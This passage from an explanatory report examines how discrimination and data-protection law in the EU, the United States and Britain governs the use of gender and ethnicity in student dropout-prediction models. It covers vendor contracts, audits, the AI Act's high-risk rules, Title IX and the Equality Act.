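Evidence that flagging students helps them is the hardest to get. Even data from a statewide system with almost 1,900 students near its cut-off couldn't show whether it helps, so one college is very unlikely to find out alone. A vendor with many customers could combine their data or run a trial, and report the results for women and men separately. It should also report what help the flagged students received, since a college with fewer advisors may not get the same benefit.

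McConvey and colleagues recommend writing some of this into the contract, with regular audits shared with student representatives, penalties if gaps exceed an agreed size, and a right to have the model retrained. They also warn that a single college has little bargaining power and that audit rights often achieve little because the systems are complex and vendors don't cooperate. A college has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still choose another product or spend the money on advisors.

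## What does discrimination law permit and require?

A contract can give a college the right to audit a model or have it retrained, but discrimination law limits how the college may use gender. In the European Union, the United States and Britain, a school can generally keep gender data for an audit, but using gender to decide which students to flag carries much more legal risk. Courts have decided few cases about student models, so most of the answers come from general rules and from cases on other subjects.

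### Different treatment and neutral rules

Treating a student worse because of their sex is direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. A school that applies one rule to everyone can still discriminate indirectly if the rule puts one sex at a disadvantage and the school can't justify it. American lawyers call this disparate impact.

At a threshold of 0.60, the model that includes gender flags the boys among the 100 pupils who have an earlier failure, but not the girls who have one. If a flag brings tutoring, the switch test shows that each of those girls misses out because the school recorded her as a girl. At a threshold of 0.30, switching gender changes nobody's flag, so it would be hard to find a pupil who lost anything because the model used gender.

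The model without gender flags everyone with an earlier failure. This rule is neutral, but it flags twice as many boys as girls. Which sex is at a disadvantage depends on whether a flag brings help or stigma. The school could defend the rule because pupils with an earlier failure fail far more often, but this defence is weaker if another model identifies as many failing pupils with a smaller gap between boys and girls.

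Separate thresholds treat girls and boys differently by design, but the effect on pupils varies. Suppose the school keeps gender in the model and sets the threshold at 0.50 for girls and 0.60 for boys. It then flags every pupil with an earlier failure, as the model without gender does, so nobody loses a flag because of sex. If the school instead gives spare places to girls without an earlier failure, boys with the same record and a higher risk get no place and would have a much stronger complaint.

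Proxies are harder to classify. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people swim free if they had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords ruled that charging a 61-year-old man was direct sex discrimination, although the council's rule didn't mention sex. A school where every boy plays football and every girl plays netball might face the same argument if its model used sport as an input. But a court might treat sport as neutral because boys can play netball, whereas the law set a different pension age for each sex.

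### Equality law in the European Union

EU law protects students against ethnic discrimination more fully than against sex discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers education, but the 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services excludes it. The 2006 directive on employment covers vocational training, which the Court of Justice has interpreted broadly enough to include much university study. School pupils' protection against sex discrimination depends mostly on national law, which can differ between member states.

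A statistical difference between the sexes may not justify using gender in a model. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when the data supported it. The court relied on the aims of the directive that contained the exemption, so the ruling doesn't settle whether schools may use gender in their models.

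### Is a dropout flag high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, apart from a short list of banned practices. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, which has four uses in education:

- deciding access or admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the outcomes steer a person's learning
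- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Neither the list nor the examples on the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page include predicting dropout. The closest match is the second use. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit that use to evaluations that count towards a final decision, such as a course grade. They exclude software that tracks students' engagement and progress and gives teachers insights, so a flag that prompts a tutor to call a student is probably not high-risk.

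The same prediction can become high-risk if the school uses it for another purpose. Admitting college students by predicted success, or assigning pupils to particular courses or programmes, falls under the first use. Using predictions to choose a pupil's course level or special-education placement falls under the third. Under the draft guidelines, a placement tool is high-risk even if teachers can overrule it. A European school that used risk scores to choose pupils for a special programme, as the Racine middle schools did, would probably need to follow the high-risk rules.

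There is still room for disagreement about which educational systems count as high-risk. The Act refers to outcomes that "steer the learning process", which could cover more than final grades. The draft guidelines also mention recommending remedial modules as one possible use of an evaluation, so a system that automatically assigns remedial work is a borderline case. In *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), the AI Accountability Lab asked for clarification of the high-risk criteria, focusing on education. On its page for the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, the European Commission warns that the examples aren't exhaustive and may change. The draft isn't binding, and no court appears to have ruled on a dropout flag.

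A system on the list isn't labelled high-risk if it only does something minor, such as preparing files for an assessment, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Student models profile people because they use personal data to predict how someone will perform, so a listed student model can't use the exemption. The profiling rule doesn't add unlisted models to the list.

### Duties on data and bias

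According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider of a high-risk system must ensure that its training and test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The provider is usually the vendor, but a university that builds its own system is also a provider.

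Providers of student models have to state what they assume the data measure. A vendor that predicts teachers' grades, for example, should explain whether it assumes grades measure only knowledge or also effort. Providers also have to pay special attention to outputs that influence later inputs. For example, if a flagged student gets help and passes, the result is recorded as a pass in next year's training data.

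Article 10 doesn't set a maximum gap or specify whether to use equalized odds, calibration or another measure. Technical standards might make the duty more specific, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has come out.

A public school that buys a high-risk system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. The 2026 amendment lets the school reuse relevant parts of its data-protection assessment.

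### Why gender data is easier to hold than ethnicity data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex. The European Commission's draft guidelines also describe age and gender as outside the protected list, in an example about border cameras.

Data protection law gives sex less protection than some other attributes, so a school can hold gender data for an audit under the ordinary rules. It needs a lawful basis and a clear purpose, and it should collect only the data that purpose requires. The weaker protection in data law doesn't make it any easier to justify treating girls and boys differently.

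For ethnicity, the school needs a specific exception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, created one in a new Article 4a. It allows the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary, under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work.
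- The school limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, and the school documents it.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or sees the data.
- The school deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the storage period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data wouldn't do.

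The earlier version of this exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers institutions that use such systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. A school can now rely on it to audit a dropout flag by ethnicity even if the flag isn't high-risk, but it has no duty to audit such a flag. The amendment's introduction explains that bias can also arise from how an institution uses a system, and in systems that aren't high-risk.

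Two of the conditions make good auditing harder. An outside auditor would usually need access to the data, and a school that deletes it after one correction can't repeat the audit the next year. National law may offer another basis for keeping the data. Article 4a permits a school only to process the data, not to treat students differently by ethnic group, and it is unclear how far "correction" covers flagging current students by group.

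### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to an explanation for people affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected applicant could use this right, but a struggling student missed by an ordinary early warning system probably couldn't.

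The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions take priority, so Article 86 matters only where those rules give no such right.

The GDPR rules cover decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. No court appears to have decided whether the ruling also applies to a risk score that a tutor follows almost automatically.

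If the right applies, a chart of SHAP values may not be enough. The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that an organisation can't satisfy the GDPR just by handing over a complex formula. It suggested that the organisation could instead tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is similar to the switch test.

### When the EU rules apply

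The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Students probably can't use Article 86 before then, because it depends on the high-risk classification. Article 4a, the GDPR and national equality law already apply.

Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on each year's results, as Wisconsin did, counts as a significant change.

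### The United States

Three federal provisions matter most. Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 prohibits sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution binds public schools and universities. None of them stops a school from keeping gender data for an audit.

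A public school that uses gender in its model needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification", the test the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Virginia* (1996). Accuracy alone may not be enough. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a higher minimum age for men to buy weak beer by showing that police had arrested 2 percent of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of young women. The Court found the link too weak. Gender predicted low grades much better at the Japanese university, but an American college would still have to justify judging each man partly by the results of other men.

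Race is even harder to defend as an input. To use race, public institutions have to pass the strictest constitutional test, and in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case didn't concern tutoring or risk flags, but a college that used race to allocate either would take a large legal risk.

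The Education Department's Title IX regulations, as of the end of 2025, contain a rule that fits early warning systems well. Schools may not use materials for appraising or counselling students that permit or require different treatment by sex, with a narrow exception for removing sex bias. If such a tool puts a substantially disproportionate number of one sex in a classification, the school must make sure that discrimination in the tool isn't the cause. If the rule covers early warning systems, it counts against using gender as an input and requires something like an audit when a model mostly flags boys. The rule long predates machine learning, and no court appears to have applied it to a model that predicts student performance.

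Admissions follow different rules. Title IX doesn't cover admissions to private undergraduate colleges, so those colleges have more freedom to consider sex. Where Title IX does cover admissions, its regulations prohibit any admission criterion that disadvantages one sex, unless the criterion validly predicts success and no available alternative would disadvantage that sex less.

### American claims based on unequal impact

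A student who complains only that a neutral model flags one group more often has a weak federal case. Unequal results don't violate the Constitution without discriminatory intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans in Massachusetts although more than 98 percent of the veterans were men. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), it ruled that private individuals can't sue under the Title VI regulations on unequal impact, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

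Since 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing from that role. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows and to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the unequal-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department has separate regulations, so schools should check their current wording. The order didn't repeal any statute, and students can still sue over deliberate differences in treatment.

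These changes make a gap between groups less of a legal risk for a school, but correcting the gap by group remains legally risky. Choosing between neutral models is legally safer. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a selective high school's new admissions policy. The policy didn't consider race, but critics said it aimed to change the racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By the same reasoning, a school could probably pick the model with the smaller gap, provided the model treats students with the same record alike, but this reasoning is untested for statistical models.

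The Title IX regulations also allow some affirmative action where past conditions limited one sex's participation. A college might cite this provision to defend extra support for women in engineering, but it is much less clear that the provision would cover a lower threshold for every woman in the college.

State law can be stricter. California prohibits discrimination in state-funded programmes, and its regulations cover criteria with a discriminatory effect. Its constitution also bars public education from giving preference by sex or race. A public college there could face a complaint about a neutral model and still be unable to respond by setting separate thresholds by sex or race. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI used in important decisions, including decisions about education enrolment and opportunities. The legislature later postponed the law's effective date to June 2026 to allow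 time for revisions, so colleges there need to check which version applies.

### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 covers schools, colleges and universities in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own legislation. A school may not discriminate in admissions, in how it provides education or by subjecting a pupil to any other detriment. Sex and ethnicity are protected characteristics throughout education, but age isn't protected for school pupils.

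Direct sex discrimination is unlawful whatever the motive, unless a specific exception applies. A gender input is therefore hard to defend if it causes a girl to miss tutoring that a boy with the same record would get. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that Birmingham had discriminated unlawfully by providing fewer grammar-school places for girls than for boys, which meant that girls needed higher marks to get in.

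A neutral model can be lawful even if it puts one sex at a disadvantage, as long as it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Supreme Court decided in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that a group can rely on statistics showing that it does worse under a rule, without explaining why. An audit could therefore give pupils the evidence for a claim, and the school would then have to justify the model.

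State schools and most universities also have a public sector equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity when they make decisions, including the decision to buy a model. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty because it hadn't done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't accept the manufacturer's secrecy about the training data as an excuse. A college that can't inspect its vendor's model would be in a similar position, so testing the outputs by gender is the obvious way to comply.

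Like the GDPR, British data law treats ethnicity, but not sex, as a special category of data. It also has a specific provision for monitoring equality of opportunity, which gives schools a clearer basis for auditing by ethnicity than Article 4a does. Schools should check what their gender column records, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. Gender reassignment is a separate protected characteristic under the Act.

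The Act allows proportionate "positive action" if a school reasonably thinks that pupils who share a characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs or participate less. The Department for Education's advice to schools gives the example of catch-up classes for Roma children. A reading group for boys who are behind could also qualify. A lower threshold for all girls would be harder to justify, because it would also reach girls who don't need help. The school would also have to explain why a better model or more places for everyone wouldn't work.

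### What a school may do with gender

| | Hold gender data for an audit | Use gender as an input | Correct by gender | Apparently undecided in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, under ordinary data-protection rules | The AI Act doesn't ban it, but national equality law may | Depends on national law | Whether a flag that assigns remedial work is high-risk |
| United States | Yes | Risky, especially for public schools | Separate thresholds are risky; choosing a fairer neutral model is safer | Whether a student model is a counselling tool under Title IX |
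| Britain | Yes, and public bodies will usually need it to meet their equality duty | Probably unlawful if it costs a pupil help or a place | Only if it meets the conditions for positive action | Whether positive action can cover separate thresholds |
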